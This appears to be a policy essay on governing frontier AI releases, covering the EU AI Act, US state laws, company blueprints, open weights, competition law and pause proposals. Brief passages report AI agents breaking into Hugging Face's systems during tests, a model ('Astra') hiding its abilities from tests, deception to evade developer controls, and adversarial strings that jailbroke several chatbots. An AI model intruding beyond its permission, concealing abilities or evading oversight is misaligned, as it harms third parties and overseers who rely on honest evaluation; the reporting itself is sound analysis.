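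Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. GPT-4 would have qualified, by Epoch AI's estimate. The European Commission can also add models trained with less computation because of their abilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

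The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million. A company does not need approval to launch a model in Europe, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing.

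Critics object that the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without setting an acceptable level of risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, under which each developer defines the level of risk it accepts and justifies its choice. Two companies could therefore test similar models, reach opposite decisions about release and both claim to have followed the law. The Commission can challenge a lenient standard, but it would have no legal limit to cite.

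The American state laws have the same gap. Even without an agreed safety test, a regulator could set partial standards, such as how long a safeguard must withstand skilled testers' attempts to break it before a company can rely on it.

### Testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed a national version of this approach in June 2026, in its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress would adopt the main duties in the state laws, including annual audits, and override state laws that covered the same risks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model.

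If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted Congress to bar federal agencies from running unevaluated frontier systems on government computers. That would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, since the government is a large customer.

The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in a document with the same title. The institute worried most that Congress could override the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop methods for measuring some of the risks. In the meantime, companies might face no working state or federal law.

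The review also found that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", although the duties to test models and protect whistleblowers depended on that term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not agreed on which incidents companies must report.

Another problem is that the company would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and choose what to redact. An annual audit would not solve this if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its framework. The reviewer suggested that companies file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions. This would be an easy way to improve the state laws too, because officials could check for missing facts without publishing anything useful to criminals.

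One advantage of the blueprint over the state laws is that CAISI's staff would not depend on the developer for their pay and could use classified information about weapons. Under California's law, a company can choose its outside testers or do most of the work itself. If CAISI found a serious fault and the company launched anyway, the public would learn that the company had gone against the government's advice. In March 2023, by contrast, Google launched Bard against its reviewers' advice, and the public learned of this only because employees talked to reporters.

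Anthropic published a competing plan eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. The two companies agreed that an outsider should test models but disagreed about whether that outsider should be able to block a release.

### Models that companies use before releasing them

Rules that apply at release can miss a danger that starts earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first. Staff might use a model to write software, run experiments or help build its successor for months before a customer sees it.

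METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) why testing an AI model before release differs from testing an ordinary product. An unreleased medical device can hardly hurt the public, but someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. METR points out that a check just before release does little to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

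Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, argues that models should be assessed on a regular schedule rather than at release. This would let assessors examine models that a company had no plans to release, and the company would have less reason to rush the assessment to meet a launch date. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

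Scheduled assessments can also come too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, so an assessor who came every three months might have arrived after the launch. Regular assessments would work better with an extra one whenever a company's newest model was much stronger than the last.

The state laws already cover internal use to a limited extent. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot request these summaries. OpenAI's blueprint would go further by having certified outsiders periodically assess powerful internal models and any progress towards self-improving AI.

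Rules for reporting internal incidents can be hard to write. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, without any reported deaths or injuries. Under California's definition, such an event would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had used deception to get around its developer's controls, and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes such behaviour in tests designed to draw it out. OpenAI's blueprint might also leave out such events, because its reporting duty mostly covers models already in use outside the company. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

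Two recent proposals would restrict internal use directly. In one, a LessWrong forum post titled *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggested that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor. For at least ten days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. Lawmakers could later lengthen the wait to up to 90 days.

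Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, took almost the opposite approach. He would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use that model for 90 days. This would let many more people look for faults, as Bing Chat's users did in 2023. It would also pressure companies to release models they considered too dangerous for the public, since holding one back would slow their research.

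### Putting a name on the decision

Even a detailed safety report may not reveal who decided to release a model or who objected. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided and describe the evidence, any challenge to the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards.

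An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The summary would name the person responsible and any leader who overrode a serious warning, but not the employees who objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run, because these can determine the outcome long before launch.

Gennai and Bloomberg's sources gave different accounts of whether she or the group of senior leaders made the final decision on Bard. Such a record would have shown who did, and preserved the reviewers' advice and the reason for rejecting it. State laws that require only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments would have revealed none of this, because most of the problems the reviewers found were more ordinary than that.

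A company could start publishing these summaries without waiting for a law or for its competitors. But Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think publication is enough. They want contracts, and later laws, to give an outsider the authority to stop a release. If a record cannot lead to a correction or penalty, they write, "the name is decoration." Leaders might also become too cautious or record objections only for show, so the researchers want reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not simply whether it turned out badly.

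### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Kestrel, the imaginary model whose safeguards a tester quickly broke, shows the limits of disclosure. Suppose only California's law applied. If Kestrel could cut off a region's power without human direction, the company would have to assess that risk under its framework and summarise the results. It could redact the details of the tester's method for public safety, then publish the report and release the model on the same day. If a criminal had to direct the attack, the law might not treat it as a catastrophic risk.

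The outcome would then depend on what the company had promised in its framework. If it had promised not to release a model with broken safeguards, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. If it had promised only to consider the test results, it might owe nothing. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make weaker ones.

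When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published its doubts about the outside tests of the model the same day, which suggests that admitting a problem does not always stop a release. Outside groups now score developers on how much they disclose, but a company could earn a high score by fully describing an inadequate test.

A disclosure requirement can still influence a company before it publishes anything. Executives may be less willing to override a warning if they expect to explain the decision later, and employees can report a false statement to the attorney general. Injured people could use a published report as evidence in court that the company knew about a danger, although the New York and Illinois laws do not let people sue a company for violating them. These pressures are strongest when the company expects someone to find out and when the possible penalty is large compared with its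 profits.

California and New York let a company publish its transparency report at the moment of release, which gives outsiders no chance to respond beforehand. Requiring publication a few weeks earlier would give researchers, customers and state officials time to object, and would add little burden when a company already plans its launches months ahead. A company could still fix or withdraw a hosted chatbot after a late objection, but an objection to downloadable weights would help only if it arrived before launch and the company was willing to listen.

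## The view that no small group should hold this power

Disclosure laws leave release decisions with companies, and licensing gives officials a veto. Some people distrust both because each leaves a few people in control of a technology that could affect everyone. They would spread that power by publishing model weights, enforcing competition law, building models with public money or giving ordinary citizens a say. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) borrows from constitutional law and proposes dividing authority over AI among many bodies that can check one another, much as a federal system divides a government's powers.

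### How many companies can build a frontier model

For most of 2023, OpenAI led the field. The public could not use a rival that matched GPT-4 on standard tests until Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024.

The cost of training kept most others out. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up spending on chips, energy and staff. They found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the cost of training the largest models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Costs have since risen slightly more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI data to put the most expensive run up to July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's, which is about a doubling every year.

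Final training runs took a small share of the computing budget for research at all three companies Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI. A company at the frontier also has to pay for many experiments to learn which ideas work at a large scale, while companies behind it can copy the ideas that worked. Total spending is therefore a better measure of the barrier to entry than the cost of a final run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

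A small number of companies also control the hardware. Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips, and its programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia products, so developers who switch to another company's chips must also change software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips too, but in January 2025 customers could only rent them through those companies' cloud services, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission.

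A new entrant could not easily build its own data centres. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers nearly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024.

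OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 600,000. These figures are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for other things.

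Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the leading chatbot developer, used 10% to 15% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Enough hardware exists for more frontier developers than there are now, if someone can pay for it and its owners agree to rent it out.

More companies have reached the frontier since 2023. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the Stanford University institute HAI, lists six in the top tier in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The ranking is based on people comparing two models' answers and choosing the better one. Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek 1,424, a gap that predicts people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Votes on everyday questions can miss differences in harder work, but the frontier has clearly expanded from one company to a very small group.

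### What the cloud companies got for their money

The FTC's staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The table shows the sums that the companies and the press had made public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
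| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The FTC's staff called this circular spending because much of the investment returned to the investor as payment for computing. The arrangement also reduced the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the cloud company could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself.

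At least one agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model until it was also available on its partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. A developer may therefore have to consider an investor's contract as well as its own safety tests when it chooses a launch date. The report does not name the companies, and the rights varied between partnerships, so these cases do not show that a cloud company ever delayed a particular chatbot.

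The cloud companies also learned from their partners. Several agreements gave them access to models, training methods or other technology, and one company called its partnership a "bridge" to becoming a significant developer itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main suppliers are therefore also their competitors.

These three partnerships belong to a larger network. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In November 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

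### Falling prices and the open-weight lag

While the newest models become more expensive to build, older abilities quickly become cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a standard test fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Other estimates it cites range from about 3 to 1,000, depending on the test and performance level. Training becomes cheaper too. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have built an equally powerful model for $450,000, according to Seger and colleagues.

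Lower prices let more people use AI but do not give them control over it. A hospital that rents a model for a tenth of last year's price still depends on an owner who can change, restrict or withdraw it. Downloading the weights removes that dependence, so the gap between open-weight and hosted models matters more to this debate than prices do.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. The British government's AI testing body found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

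The estimated gap between open models and the leading companies' models depends on the test used. A post on the LessWrong forum, *How far behind are open models*, compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably a better guide. All these estimates also leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them. The public can download models close to what the leading companies were selling half a year ago, but those models are further behind what the companies' own staff use today.

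The short gap also depends on companies that may stop releasing their best models openly. Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the six leading Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If they started charging for their best models instead of giving them away, the gap could grow quickly.

### The case for publishing weights

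When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness would let more developers build with the technology and more people examine it for faults and help fix them. Openness also suited Meta commercially, because the company earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to a model, and it could use other people's improvements in its own products.

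Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a more political argument that month in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to regulate frontier models. Howard compared a model to a computer or a pen, which people can use for almost anything. A model's maker cannot guarantee that every use will be safe, so in his view a law requiring this guarantee would in practice restrict who may have the model at all.

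Howard argued that under such a law, the companies' staff, some officials and anyone who stole the weights would still have the full version of powerful models, while everyone else would get a limited product. If the models were as powerful as the law's supporters feared, the small group with full access could dominate the rest of society, and ambitious people would compete to join it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let as many people as possible study the technology and build defences. He compared this with the Enlightenment, when societies spread knowledge and political power despite warnings that ordinary people would misuse them.

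Howard is right that restricting release does not restrict the developer. But his remedy depends on wide access helping defenders at least as much as attackers, which is plausible for many kinds of misuse but much less plausible for some of the worst.

### When openness helps attackers more

Seger and colleagues examined this assumption in detail and concluded that publishing software and AI models had been very beneficial overall up to 2023, but that some future models would probably be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". To work out whether a publication favours attack or defence, they used a set of questions by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The questions cover whether attackers could have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can understand and use it, how many people will help find a solution, whether a good solution exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs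 it.

Ordinary software usually does well on these questions. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, a programmer can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. A flaw in an AI model is harder to fix because researchers often cannot tell what causes it. Some problems come from society rather than the model, such as people's readiness to believe a fake video. Users may also refuse a safety update to a model because, unlike a software update, which normally protects the person who installs it, it often stops them from doing something they wanted to do.

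Attackers do not need much money either. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost 0.2 to 6 cents. An attacker who finds one serious flaw in a power grid's software may need only a few answers.

Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards on other models. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to generate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

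Cybersecurity has since provided a clearer example. The browser Firefox publishes its source code, so anyone can read a security fix before most users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, but they also have to deliver each fix to millions of computers, and even with a better model they depend on people to install it.

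Because the weights are public, Z.ai cannot stop such use or recall the model. The risk also depends on what attackers already have, so Bateman and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, other models and existing tools. By that standard, the tenth model with a given ability adds much less risk than the first.

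### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues identified three things people hope to gain from open weights and asked whether people could get them with less risk.

| Aim | What open weights contribute | Less risky alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Anyone can search for faults and retrain the model to see what it might do | Release in stages; access for independent auditors; rewards for reporting safety failures |
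| Faster progress | Developers can adapt the model, and researchers can study its inner workings | Special access for researchers; downloads for vetted partners; add-ons that the developer reviews |
| Wider control | More people can build on the model and profit from it | Citizens' assemblies; board members chosen by the public; regulation |

The alternatives are weaker than open weights in some ways. Researchers with ordinary paid access often learn too little about a model. One team studying the effects of a training method could not compare two families of OpenAI models because it did not know whether both started from the same base model. Other researchers need to change a model's internal values directly, which requires nearly complete access. But in 2023 their techniques did not yet work on the largest models, and many university researchers lacked the computers to run them.

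Rewards for reporting faults have had mixed results. An early OpenAI contest with $20,000 in prizes drew more than 1,500 entries, but the entries revealed little that the company's own testers had not already found.

Special access also lets the company choose its critics. It can favour friendly researchers, or limit what researchers see and so control which questions they can study. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body, with members from several kinds of organisation, could decide who gets access. This would solve much of the problem if the company had to accept the body's decisions. Under a voluntary scheme, the company could still refuse access to a researcher who might embarrass it.

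Open weights contribute least to the third aim. Seger and colleagues divide that aim into who develops AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. Publishing weights helps most with development and a little with profits, because companies can then build products without paying the original developer. It gives the public almost no say in the rules. Meta alone decided to publish Llama 2, and people who thought this was dangerous had no vote.

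### The dangers of keeping models closed

Supporters of openness reply that secrecy and a few gatekeepers are dangerous too. Google's unpublished warnings about Bard and OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 support this argument. The owner of a closed model, or a government that can pressure the owner, can also cut off everyone who depends on the model, as happened to users of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

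Keeping a model closed does not automatically provide the safety that justifies closing it. Bateman and colleagues point out that a developer might let customers alter a hosted model extensively and barely monitor its use. The public would then bear many of the risks of an open model without getting its benefits.

A company that wrongly withholds a model can correct the mistake by publishing it later, but it cannot undo publication. This favours waiting when a model has a new and dangerous ability, though not forever, because a few companies could use the delay to become too powerful for anyone to challenge. A sensible compromise would be to release the weights once defenders have had time to prepare and similar abilities are already widespread. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when those conditions were met, since Seger and colleagues warn that companies may use safety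 as an excuse to protect themselves from competition.

### Whether "open" AI is really independent

Another criticism is that open weights do little to reduce the power of large companies. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued this in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

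They accept that openness can make a model easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But building a new one takes computing power, data and a great deal of human labour, which openness doesn't supply. They write, in a passage that Seger and colleagues quote, that developers make "highly significant 'editorial' decisions" while building a model from scratch. People who download the model later inherit those decisions, such as which languages the training text covered.

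They also argue that openness can strengthen the company that practises it. Programmers build most AI models with free tools that began at large companies, mainly Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Outsiders who use a company's tools and models improve them without pay, learn skills that make them convenient recruits, and create products that work well with the company's own. The company can also cite this activity when it lobbies against regulation.

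Meta's Llama 2 licence restricted rivals, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as its systems became more powerful. People who rely on a company's generosity for open models can stop getting new ones whenever the company changes its strategy, although they keep the old ones.

Widder, West and Whittaker are right that Llama 2 did not enable many people to train a frontier model. But a university that runs a model on its own computers is freer than one that rents access, even if the same company made both models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have also published strong models, though neither is one of the American companies that own most of the hardware.

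### Competition law

Competition law targets the concentration more directly. An authority can block a merger, make a company sell part of its business or forbid contracts that shut out rivals. In AI, it could cancel an agreement that ties a developer to one cloud company, or require the cloud company to rent chips to the developer's competitors on fair terms.

A US judge has already applied one of these remedies to a chatbot. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, after ruling that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He wanted to stop Google from using the same methods to dominate AI assistants.

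Authorities have been less successful with the investment partnerships. The CMA looked at Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection, and at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and closed all three cases without taking action. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Merger law was designed for companies that buy one another, but a cloud company can gain much of the same influence by taking a minority stake, supplying the computers and negotiating early access to the models.

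American officials disagreed about what the evidence showed. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement of the staff report that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of important resources. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but told readers to skip the chapter on possible harms, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of five companies could not support predictions about the industry. Ferguson, who became chairman three days later, still wanted the agency to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers to weaken future rivals.

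An investigation can have some effect even if it ends without an order. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership, although this did not change who owned the computers.

Even strict enforcement would only divide the power among more companies. Ten competing developers would give customers more choice than five and make it harder for any one to dominate, but people who do not use chatbots would still have no say in what the companies released.

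### Models built with public money

Governments could instead pay for models that belong to the public. Switzerland has tried this. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open". They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

Besides the weights, the Swiss team published the training code, the methods for reconstructing the training data and intermediate versions saved during training, under a licence that allows commercial use. The larger of the two models has 70 billion weights. It was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if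 the pages had been collected before the request.

Part of the criticism by Widder, West and Whittaker does not apply to Apertus, because a public body made the "editorial" decisions and documented them. Researchers can examine how the training data shaped the model, which they cannot do with most open-weight models. A Swiss hospital or court can also run Apertus without sending private records to a foreign company.

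But Apertus is not a frontier model. At its release it performed about as well as open-weight models from the year before. Training the larger version took around 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which had finished training three years earlier. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using well over a hundred times as many chips as Alps contained. To catch up, a country would have to spend about as much as the companies do, and a single gigawatt data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars.

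A public model can serve schools, courts and researchers without leading the field, and it gives them an alternative if a company raises its prices or withdraws a product. But it does not affect what frontier companies decide to release. A government that built a frontier model would itself become one of the small groups this view distrusts, unless parliament, courts or the public could control how officials used it.

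### Asking citizens

The remaining remedy leaves the models with their developers but gives ordinary people some control over them. In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, published an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models with a constitution, a list of principles about how they should behave. A model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgements shape its later behaviour. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list, and the experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote one.

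The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They could also add their own statements for others to vote on. Polis groups people who vote alike and finds the statements that every group supports, so a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one.

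The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most subjects but were divided on a few, such as whether the AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Anthropic removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, dropped those without broad support, and rewrote the rest as principles. About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage rather than behaviour to avoid.

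Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own list. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them similarly helpful and harmless, so public participation did not make the model less useful. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, race and disability. The two models' answers were much alike on political opinions.

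The experiment gave participants limited power. Anthropic chose the opening statements, decided which contributions to leave out and controlled how the final list became training data. The participants were all American, although people around the world use Claude. Anthropic did not put the public's model on sale, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a model, how it should be tested or what risk they would accept.

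A citizens' assembly could take up those questions. Organisers would pick members by lottery, as for a jury, and give them several weekends to hear from experts on different sides and reach recommendations. This would be too slow for a release as quick as Astra's, so an assembly could set general limits in advance, such as how strong the evidence must be before a company publishes weights that could help someone attack a power grid. Technical staff would then apply those limits to particular models.

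The company would also have to obey. Seger and colleagues describe one way to ensure this, a "golden share" that can outvote all the company's other shares. A trust would own the share, and a committee of citizens chosen by lottery or election would run the trust. The committee could stop a release that the directors and investors wanted. It would need its own advisers, because members who relied on the company's staff for all their technical information would find it hard to disagree with them. It would also need a law requiring the share or a company willing to issue it, and a company has little reason to let others veto its most profitable decisions.

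## The view that development should halt until the public has agreed

Setting up a citizens' assembly, a licensing agency or a public laboratory takes time, and companies would keep building stronger models in the meantime. Some people therefore want development to stop until the public has agreed that it should continue. They want controls on the training of new models as well as on their release.

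### The letter of March 2023

In late March 2023, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in its first report, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, although some people on the early list denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

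The signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause covering every important developer, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Companies could keep selling their existing chatbots. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how developers followed them.

This view holds that the people who bear the risks of AI should have a say in its development. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should automate away all jobs or build minds that might replace humans, and said that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Someone who never opens ChatGPT could still lose a job to AI or suffer in an attack planned with it, but cannot vote to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. Altman could not solve the problem by having OpenAI wait,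 because its rivals would carry on. If so, only a halt that binds all developers would give the public time to decide.

The signatories said less about how the public would decide. They left the safety rules to laboratories and experts, and proposed no vote or citizens' panel. After six months, developers could have resumed training without asking anyone else whether they wanted stronger models.

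No laboratory announced a pause in response. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, released Grok about seven months after the letter. The British government published its AI policy on the day of ITPro's report and promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

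### Arguments against a halt

Some of the first critics thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. The signatories had cited a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that talk of powerful future minds distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws that made companies open and accountable.

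A government could do both, and the signatories had also asked for liability rules and better oversight. But the critics were right that halting training would not address the chatbots already in use. The fear of losing control of AI has become harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

Checking compliance would have been difficult. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause applied to models larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so its competitors could not have known what the limit was. A limit on computing power would be clearer, and inspectors could probably find the largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips in data centres. But such a limit can miss a model that becomes more capable through further training, as Ball warned, so inspectors would need to know how the chips were being used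 as well as where they were.

The signatories pointed out that society had already stopped or restricted other dangerous work, including human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Those restrictions were easier to impose because cloning had no industry comparable to today's AI companies behind it, and the US government could pause much of the virus research by withholding its grants, as it did in 2014.

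American opponents also worry about China. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" in March 2026 because China would move ahead. The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, so a six-month halt in the United States alone could use up much of its lead, and an open-ended halt would eliminate it. American restraint might slow Chinese developers a little, since some of them train on American models' answers, but nobody knows how much.

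Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he would accept a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. He preferred to restrict China's access to chips and American models so that democracies could slow down.

Another objection is that progress would speed up once the halt ended. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the halt, they could start training a much larger model as soon as it ended. Suppose spending on the largest training run would otherwise double each year, roughly the recent rate. After a six-month halt, the next run could be about 1.4 times as expensive as the last one, a modest jump. After five years it could be 32 times as expensive, and people would have had no intermediate models to learn from. The real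 jump might be smaller, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. The objection is weak against the six-month halt proposed in 2023 but serious against a long halt that does not limit chip production.

Waiting also harms people who have not agreed to wait. If a stronger model would have helped doctors find a treatment, a halt would leave some patients sick who could have been treated. Supporters can answer that a society can end a mistaken halt but may be unable to recover from a catastrophe. That answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which experts still dispute.

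*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes a narrower halt that depends on test results. If a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause the relevant work, and other developers would be told and pause similar work. They would resume only after adding safeguards that met an agreed standard. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The proposal would avoid stopping harmless work, but it would fail if a model hid its abilities, as Astra could. It would also let technical staff rather than the public decide when to resume.

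### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

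The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised its own 2023 statement on extinction risk, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right. The institute later listed more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

Public consent was now an explicit condition, but the signatories did not define it. They did not say whether a majority in an opinion poll or a vote in parliament would count, or whether every country would have to agree. The ban would also not affect most chatbot releases. A company could keep releasing stronger models until one turned out to be superintelligent, and developers have no agreed test to predict which model that will be.

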